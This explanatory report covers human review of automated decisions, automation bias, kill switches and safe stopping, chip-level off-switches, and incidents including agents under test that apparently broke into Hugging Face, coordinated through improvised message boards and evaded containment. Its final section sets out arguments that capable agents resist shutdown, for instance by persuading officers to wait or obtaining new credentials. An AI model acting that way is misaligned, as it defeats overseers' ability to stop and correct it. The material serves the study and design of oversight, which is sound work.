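|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes them | 20 errors removed | 28.5 errors added |
| Reviewer leaves them | 30 errors remain | 921.5 stay right |

The total rises from 50 errors to 58.5 because the 3% rate applies to nineteen times as many decisions as the 40% rate.

In general, let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

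e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, or equivalently if

c/f > (1 − e)/e

In the example, the right-hand side is 19 and the reviewer's ratio is about 13. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 57% of the errors or spoil only 2.1% of the right decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of the reviewer's changes must be correct, but here only 20 of 48.5 are. An office can estimate that share by rechecking a sample of overrides, without finding the errors the reviewer missed.

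The same reviewer would help with a worse system. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, review would cut the errors to 87. If only 10 were wrong, it would raise them to about 36. Review adds errors when the system's error rate is below f/(c + f), which is about 7% in this case. A reviewer who reduces errors now can therefore start adding them once the system improves.

The formula counts all errors equally, which an office may not want to do. Suppose every wrong decision demands payment from someone who owes nothing, and every wrongful reversal cancels a valid demand. If the office considers the first twice as bad as the second, the reviewer prevents 40 units of harm and adds 28.5, so review is worthwhile. Either way, the office has to know both rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of people who work with AI, which have to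 measure how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone.

### How well people review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output too readily and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

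*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects similar findings from public services. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

People can also distrust algorithms too much. In forecasting experiments that Green cites, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. It is hard to say how many of these overrides were wrong, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

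Automation bias lowers c and distrust raises f, so the two do not cancel out. Green concludes that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions on average, but that people are typically wrong about when to depart from it.

Reviewers of AI agents face a harder task, because an agent may take dozens of steps to reach a plausible result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained an error that the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

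Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with recorded outcomes, or 39%, which is close to the catch rate in the arithmetic above. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the errors. Time spent was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

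Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* to include known-wrong cases in reviewers' training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people have to supervise agents while they work. But seeing an agent's steps may not be enough to catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could watch the agent, edit its plan and take over, yet ten of twelve attempts to compare the price of annual aquarium passes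 with that of daily tickets ended in a wrong answer.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants used the old and new interfaces to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. They found errors faster with the new one, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. Their confidence in those wrong answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface. One possible reason is that it showed a green tick wherever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it was not.

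These are laboratory results from small groups. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research on real workplaces is only beginning. A benefits officer with ten years of experience might do better than these participants, or might do worse when tired late in the day.

### Article 22 and the 41 policies

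Many laws nevertheless rely on human review. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers on US risk-assessment tools, and sorted them by what they ask of people:

- Twenty restrict or regulate decisions made "solely" by automated means.
- Fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion over the decision.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, is the best-known rule on solely automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least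 let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it might for a benefits office, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

Human intervention under Article 22 therefore resembles an appeal more than an override. Green objects that people have to ask for it after the harm has happened, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. He also argues that such laws, read literally, let an organisation escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. European and British regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that token human involvement does not count. The British data protection regulator adds that a "rubberstamped" decision still falls under Article 22.

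A good reviewer of a system that is right 99% of the time should agree with it in almost every case, yet some of this guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. An office that set a quota of overrides to prove that its reviewers were independent would probably increase f.

### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

Green argues that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. His argument runs as follows:

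1. Government algorithms make errors, can be biased and cannot respond to individual circumstances. These are reasons not to use them for decisions with serious consequences.
2. Oversight rules meet this objection by allowing the algorithms on condition that a person can check and correct them.
3. People cannot reliably do this.
4. The rules therefore make officials and the public feel safe about flawed systems without making the systems much safer.
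5. They also shift blame to the front-line worker, away from the managers and vendors who chose and built the system.

Green's main example of the fourth step is *State v. Loomis*, a case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

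The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is too strong as a universal claim. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that automatically accused people of fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, 93% of its unreviewed accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure the effect of review exactly. Still, the figures suggest that review helped a great deal, as the formula predicts for such a bad system. They also support Green's fourth step, because a system should not be used to accuse people of fraud if 44% of its accusations are wrong even after review.

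One reply to Green is that lawmakers should specify the role of the person overseeing a system. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles. Besides correcting errors, a person might take over in an emergency, explain a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, bear responsibility, or slow a process down. Someone whose job is to explain decisions needs to understand them but doesn't need the power to change them, and can be useful even if they are poor at detecting errors. This reply works for rules that openly serve one of these other purposes, but not for rules that lawmakers defend as protection against mistakes. The oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is partly meant to provide such protection.

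Others want to redesign the reviewer's tools and working conditions. US railway rules require designers of automatic train controls to limit how much information operators must process, give adequate warning before they have to act, and make errors easy to recover from. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's work a critical but overlooked part of the problem. Some interventions have worked in experiments, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Green accepts that such measures could help but doubts they can fully solve the problem, since training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In one study, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built was popular and fast but did not make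 people much more accurate.

The most convincing reply is to test the person and the system together before relying on either. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires tests of whether the intended users can use certain medical devices effectively. Green would also require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. Tests also have to compare people and the system working together with each working alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

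Green seems right about the burden of proof. An office shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured c and f on realistic cases, including some with errors that look normal. But an office that finds a high c and a low f has good reason to keep the reviewer, whatever the average study shows.

### When the machine overrides the person

Three Mile Island is an argument for preventing human override, because the pumps would have kept running if the operators had been unable to shut them off. Modern Airbus aircraft prevent override for some dangers. The pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces, and flight-envelope protection keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back therefore gets a steep climb rather than a stall.

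Stall protection depends on an aircraft's sensors. On Flight 447, the computers turned it off when the airspeed readings became unreliable, so the crew lost this protection in the kind of emergency they had practised least.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when automation keeps acting on a false reading. Boeing had added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to adjust the aircraft's handling. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control column, but MCAS would push the nose down again as long as the false reading lasted. To stop it, they had to recognise the problem and cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

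Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Crootof and colleagues report that investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, and that Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about the software, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information. Boeing had also considered and rejected a warning light for MCAS failures. The pilots had the authority to override MCAS and a switch to do so, but the design and training made it hard to recognise in time what they had to override.

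A system should be able to overrule a person only if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking correct commands. This is more likely if the limit it enforces is simple and several independent sensors agree. In a benefits office, a program could refuse to issue any demand for payment above €50,000, even if an officer insists. It should tell the officer why and let a second officer lift the limit in the rare case that the debt is real.

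### Who bears the blame

Crootof and colleagues hold that a person can legitimately be responsible for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Organisations also assign responsibility to people who lack these. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge", because they soak up legal and moral liability for the system's failure. Elish's later term, "moral crumple zone", adds the idea that this arrangement protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

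After the *McCain* collision, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief, who had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. Green accepts that the detectives should have investigated more carefully, but places more of the responsibility on the chief who chose the tool and the vendors who supplied it.

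*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting legal liability from the person in the loop to people outside it, such as those who design and deploy the system. This would give the people who can fix a bad design a stronger reason to do so. The shift should not excuse an officer who had the file, the time and the authority to review a decision but didn't. But when a clerk must approve nine hundred notices an hour, with four seconds for each, whoever set that pace is mainly responsible for the mistakes that slip through.

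## Shutting a running system down safely

Officers can override wrong notices one at a time only while there are few of them. If a faulty data feed has spoiled a whole run, the office has to halt the run itself. It can shut the agent down, but there are other ways to halt a system or limit what it does:

- A pause suspends the work and keeps its place, so the notice agent can resume later with the next case.
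- Throttling slows the system down, for example to three letters a minute where it used to send thirty.
- A rollback returns software or data to an earlier version, such as yesterday's income records.
- A withdrawal takes a system away from its users, although the developer may go on running it privately.

None of these can recall a letter that has already been sent. A rollback corrects the office's records, but the office still has to write to everyone who received a wrong demand.

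The popular term "kill switch" covers several of these measures. A US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that risk causing catastrophic damage (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*).

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

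- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a halt under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a halt under control, but leaves the power on so that its motors can hold it in place.

A heavy spinning drum may stop moving sooner with a category 1 stop, which lets its motor brake it, than with a category 0 stop, which leaves it to coast. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could move again.

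Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the accident that the stop was meant to prevent. The legal scholar Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so a sudden halt may lead to a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, with an automatic shutdown system, relief valves and physical containment as backup. In a common design, a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state, but only because engineers worked out in advance what position each valve should end up in.

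Suppose an AI system sets the feed rate and the cooling of a reactor. If someone switches the AI system off while the feed valve is open and the cooling is low, the reactor may keep heating up. A safe stop would hand control to a simpler controller, which closes the feed valve and keeps the cooling running until the temperature has fallen.

Taking over a patient's ventilator from the AI system that adjusts its pressure and oxygen is hard to do safely. Cutting power to the ventilator stops the patient's breathing support. Cutting off only the AI system leaves the ventilator on its last settings, which may be harmful. It would be safer for the ventilator to return to settings that a clinician has approved, sound an alarm and keep running. But the patient's needs change, so these settings are safe only for a while, and somebody has to reach the bedside in that time.

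A stopped system also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Its engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it depended partly on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

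Killing the notice agent's program outright resembles a category 0 stop. In a stop closer to category 1, the program would accept no new requests from the model, finish the current letter, record which notices it has sent, and only then log out of the mailing service. This is easier if each letter is an atomic operation, which ISO/IEC define as one that is guaranteed to be either performed or not performed. A stop then can't interrupt a letter between its two pages.

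That guarantee is hard to give across two organisations, because the mailing service may have accepted a letter even if its confirmation never reached the office. If each letter has a unique number, the office can check afterwards whether the service accepted it, and the service can discard a duplicate. An orderly stop is usually better for a run of letters. But if the agent is deleting case files, the office should cut it off at once, because each extra second does more harm than a half-finished task would.

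### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez describes four kinds of stop, and the simplest is an escalator's red button. Anyone can see the danger and press the button, and doing so is usually safe, but someone has to press it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was available both times, though two incidents are too few to support a firm conclusion.

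Shutting down a process plant safely also requires steps taken in the right order and operators who can interpret the instruments. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. Staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

On a railway, stopping one train changes what is safe for the others. Before radio, the guard of a stalled train in Britain had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal, so the default was to stop if communication broke down.

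On current trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The passengers also need a response to their alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, noticed little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen climbed out onto the track. Similarly, an officer who presses "pause" on an AI system and sees nothing change may start disconnecting equipment that the office needs for an orderly stop.

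AI agents combine these difficulties. Stopping one may require a sequence of steps, proof of who is giving the order and coordination between several companies. Stopping an agent in one place can leave its activity running in another, and the agent may also resist the stop. Even an agent that does not resist leaves actions pending. If the notice agent has scheduled reminders with the mailing service for next week, they will go out after the office has shut the agent down unless someone cancels them separately.

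### Where an AI system can be stopped

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from the research centre CSET, call the places where someone can stop an AI system intervention levels. Whoever has technical control of the switch at a level is its intervention owner, and this need not be the system's owner or developer. For the notice agent, the levels would look roughly like this:

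| Where | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What else it may halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | The developer or cloud company that runs the model | Seconds for one request, longer for every server | Other customers' use of the model |
| The program that drives the model | The office or its software supplier | Seconds, if the stop works from outside the program | Other work that the program does |
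| Credentials | The office's administrator or the service that issued them | Seconds, or hours if existing logins stay valid | Everything that shares the credential |
| Tools | The service behind each tool, such as the mailing company | Seconds to minutes | Other users of the tool |
| Network | The office's network staff or internet provider | Seconds to minutes | Everything on the connection, including remote repairs |
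| Chips and data centre | The cloud company or the operator of the building | Seconds once someone acts | Every job on the chip, or every customer in the building |

These times assume that the owner already knows what to switch off. Finding the right person at a cloud company outside working hours could take longer than any of the times given here.

Switches at the same level can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that staff can block one network address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. A broader action is more likely to stop the cause of the problem but disrupts more bystanders. A narrow switch would have helped in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

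The right level also depends on the incident. Blocking an account or address may be enough to stop a criminal who is using a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader switches at once. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials establish, before ordering a stop, where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked.

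The office's best first step is probably to revoke the mailing credential. This stops the agent from sending more letters, even if nobody knows what is wrong with it. If the agent shares the credential with the staff, revoking it also stops the letters they write by hand.

The controls in the program can act without waiting for an officer. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested an external stop with a cap on the number of steps, a spending limit, a pause until a person approves, and a "pattern breaker" for agents stuck in a loop. Hemingway recommends that such controls fail closed, meaning that the agent stops if the program cannot reach the control. The railway's old rule about silence works the same way. Failing closed suits letters, which can wait, but an AI system running a ventilator would need a different default.

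### Off-switches built into chips

Shutdown at the lowest level works only if someone can reach the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, but the customer can move to a provider in a less strict country. Chips on the customer's own premises are out of reach altogether.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to close this gap with chips that stop working unless someone keeps authorising them. No one can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building without an internet connection. The design therefore uses a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal fails to arrive. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would work as follows:

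1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes the number on to the authorising body.
3. If that body approves, it uses its secret key to sign a licence for this number.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance. An old licence will not work because it belongs to a different number.
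5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip that it controls.

A block might control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 chip.

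This switch is slow by design, because Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate work. If the authorising body decides to stop an agent just after renewing a three-day licence, and the agent takes 30 actions a minute, it can take almost 130,000 more before the licence expires. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but a brief network failure could halt a hospital's computers. Such a switch seems useful against the long-term misuse of stolen or diverted chips, which is Petrie's main concern, but nearly useless in an emergency that lasts an hour.

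The design also moves much of the risk to the authorising body. A thief who obtained its keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie would require several parties to use the keys together and would keep backups in different places. Even if chipmakers adopted the design now, manufacturing the chips and replacing older ones would take years.

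### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their leading models on computers they own or rent, so they can withdraw the models. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this power, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. These copies need no login to the developer's service and run without the classifiers around it. If the developer takes the weights down, new users can still copy them from people who have them.

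An expiry date would not solve the problem, because weights are a list of numbers that a separate program has to read. A developer could supply a program that stops working after a certain date, but users could delete the check or write their own program. A government could ban the model, but it would still have to find the copies.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of how far AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible. It suggests treating any model that no one could switch off after its open release as a warning line. Once such a model is released, the remaining options are to find whoever is running a harmful copy and act against them through their network connection, the services they use or the chips they rent.

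If the benefits office ran the model from downloaded weights, it would have the advantage of controlling the switch for the model's computation. Nobody else could halt its notices by withdrawing the model, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. For the same reason, it is hard to stop someone who uses downloaded weights to cause harm.

### The time budget

A stop prevents serious harm only if it finishes in time:

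detection + decision + execution + settling < time to serious harm

Detection lasts from the start of the fault until a person or program detects the fault. Decision then lasts until someone orders the stop, execution lasts until the system stops acting, and settling lasts until the system reaches a safe state.

Suppose an AI agent that prepares an office's letters starts receiving faulty data at nine, and the post leaves at noon. The office notices the fault at eleven, takes 20 minutes to decide to stop the agent and 5 to stop it, then needs 25 to remove the wrong letters from the mail sacks. That takes 170 of the 180 minutes available. If the manager who must approve the stop is away for half an hour, wrong letters will go out. A faster stop button would save at most five minutes, while an automatic check of the data at nine would save nearly two hours.

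People can make the wrong decision even when the rules are clear. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but a study that Perez cites found that they do so in only about 3% of those cases. Settling can also take longer than all the other steps in a shutdown. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants, and the water supply takes days to recover after someone halts the agent.

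Many harms build up action by action, without a single deadline like the noon post. If an agent takes r actions a minute and continues for T minutes after it goes wrong, and a share p of its actions cannot be undone, the expected number of irreversible actions is

r × T × p

If an agent takes 30 actions a minute, 2% of them irreversible, and stopping it takes 10 minutes, it will take an average of 30 × 10 × 0.02 = 6 irreversible actions before it stops. Throttling it to 3 actions a minute lowers the average to 0.6, but an irreversible action could still happen. If each action independently has a 2% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one among the 30 actions taken in those 10 minutes is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At 30 actions a minute, the agent takes 300 actions and the chance is 99.8%.

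All three factors count equally. To get from 6 to 0.6 without slowing the agent, the office could stop it within one minute or hold nine in ten of its irreversible actions for approval. Throttling has the advantage that staff can use it while still unsure about an alarm, because a false alarm then causes only some delay.

Speed also determines whether people can act on a warning. Perez cites *SafetyDrift*, a study of agents that commit violations through a series of small steps. Its monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead. At 30 actions a minute, that is about seven seconds, which is enough for a program to stop the agent but barely enough for an officer to read the alert.

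### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost a lot of money because it was slow to stop an ordinary trading program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the case in detail. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a defective function that the firm had stopped using years earlier.

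On 1 August, orders from the new code activated the old function on the eighth server. That function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. It generated 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them.

The time went mostly on detection and decision:

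- From about 8:01 an internal system sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error. The market opened at 9:30. As the SEC observed, Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.
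- Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it misbehaved, so technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading.

In one attempt to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then started up on those servers too. Rolling back is safe only if the earlier version works, and a team that does not yet know the cause of a failure cannot be sure that it does. Disconnecting the system from the market would not have required knowing the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

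Knight's system made almost 90,000 trades a minute, and a broker cannot cancel a completed trade on its own, so even stopping the system after one minute would have been too late for tens of thousands of trades. An automatic limit could have worked much faster. The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit within the first second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for some strategies of one trading group.

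### Who stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and investigators linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. Tracing the intrusion to its source took four days from the public announcement and nine from 11 July, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

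OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing and resumed the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not yet understand what the message board meant for its ability to contain the agents. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

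Once OpenAI knew what it was dealing with, it needed ten days and many separate actions to shut everything down:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Running tests, 311 software repositories the agents used for messages, and 22 administrator accounts they had created |
| 20 July | The hacking test as a whole, and outgoing network access for the research systems involved |
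| By 23 July | All known work with this family of models, and access to its weights |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Another saved version from the same family, which the earlier shutdown had missed |

No single switch would have been enough, because the agents' activity had spread across systems with different owners. Hugging Face could lock the intruders out and replace its stolen credentials, but it could not stop agents running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could stop the running tests, but that would have left the accounts the agents had created. Cutting power to the data centre would have halted the agents at once, but it would also have halted unrelated work, might have destroyed records investigators needed, and would have left the agents' files on an outside company's service.

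These dates come largely from OpenAI, which has an interest in how its response looks, though they don't make it look good. Only OpenAI held the weights, and teams across the company took part in the response, but it still took nine days after the first large shutdown effort on 20 July to find the last version. OpenAI now calls for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

### Testing a stop

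An office can have a stop button for years without anyone knowing whether it works. ISO/IEC provide for both verification and validation in tests of such controls. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, explains verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

Verification checks whether the stop meets its specification. ISO/IEC divide the tests into functional and non-functional. For the notice agent, a functional test would check whether the pause command stops the queue, and a non-functional test would measure how long the queue takes to stop, including on the busiest day of the month.

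Validation means checking whether the specified stop meets the office's needs. A pause button that halts the agent within two seconds passes verification if the specification allows five, but it fails validation if the mailing service still sends the 400 letters already in its queue.

To measure the whole delay, the office needs a drill that includes its staff. Without warning the staff on duty, a tester could feed a false income record into a copy of the system that sends letters to a dummy address. The tester then records four times: when someone notices the problem, when someone orders the stop, when the last letter leaves and when the system reaches its safe state. The slowest results matter most, because a stop that usually takes 5 minutes but once took 50 could miss a 30-minute deadline. The count of letters sent after the stop order should come from the mailing service, because the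 agent's own log may be faulty.

A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If a stop works 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The office would need 299 successes in a row to show, at the same confidence level, that the stop fails less than 1% of the time. A program can repeat the technical part that often overnight, but drills with people will always be few, so their results will be less certain.

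The drills should also include partial failures:

- The only administrator who can revoke the credential is on holiday.
- The pause command reaches seven servers out of eight.
- The mailing service does not answer.
- An automatic scheduler restarts the agent after the officer has stopped it.
- The program that carries the stop signal is itself out of order.

Perez describes malicious software, later named Triton, that attackers built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An office should therefore test its stop from outside the system, by checking that letters are no longer sent, and should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent, its tools or its suppliers. Knight's defective function had worked until 2005, when the firm moved one part of its code and did not retest the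 function.

ISO/IEC also provide for retrospective validation, which can use records from real operation. After each actual stop, the office could compare the measured delays with its time budget and count the irreversible actions. If the agent has become ten times faster since the last review and the stop still takes ten minutes, the expected damage has grown tenfold, even though the stop works as well as before.

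## Whether a capable system will let itself be switched off

The drills above test shutdown on an agent that doesn't resist. A more capable agent might recognise that a shutdown is coming and interfere, for instance by persuading the officer to wait. Controls outside the model, such as revoking a credential, don't need the agent's consent, but they offer less protection against an agent that can obtain a new credential or mislead the people who control the switch. Perez credits engineers with real progress on preventing resistance, but not with a robust solution.

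### From goals to self-preservation

The usual argument for expecting resistance has four steps:

1. A capable AI system pursues a goal.
2. After a shutdown, it usually can't reach that goal.
3. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown.
4. If it is capable enough, it will act on that reason.

The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a remark by its co-author Stuart Russell that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similarly, an agent whose goal is to post 5,000 notices can't post the rest once someone switches it off.

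The claim that AI systems pursue goals is open to doubt for trained models. Training rewards some outputs over others without writing a goal into the language model, and the resulting network may pursue a task persistently in one conversation and give up easily in the next. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that even an explicit objective in a prompt is only one influence on a model's output. But the argument doesn't require the goal to last. If an instruction to finish the batch guides the notice agent for three hours, the agent could cause trouble in that time. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent merely playing a character with a survival instinct can do real harm once it has tools.

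Shutdown obstructs only some goals. An agent told to "post notices until noon or until an officer says stop" still meets its goal if an officer tells it to stop. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, one of which may be to respect people's wishes. Staying on could then help the agent post notices but serve its goals worse overall.

Defenders reply with theorems about how common such goals are. A reward function assigns a number to each state a system can be in, and the system tries to collect as much reward as possible. If rewards are assigned at random to shutdown and to nine other states in which the system could remain, shutdown gets the highest reward only one time in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2021, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the idea to trained agents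 in 2023. They start with a reward function that favours shutdown in a situation that never came up in training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a second function that fits the training equally well. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, the second function favours staying on. When there are many such states to swap, only a small share of the functions favour shutdown.

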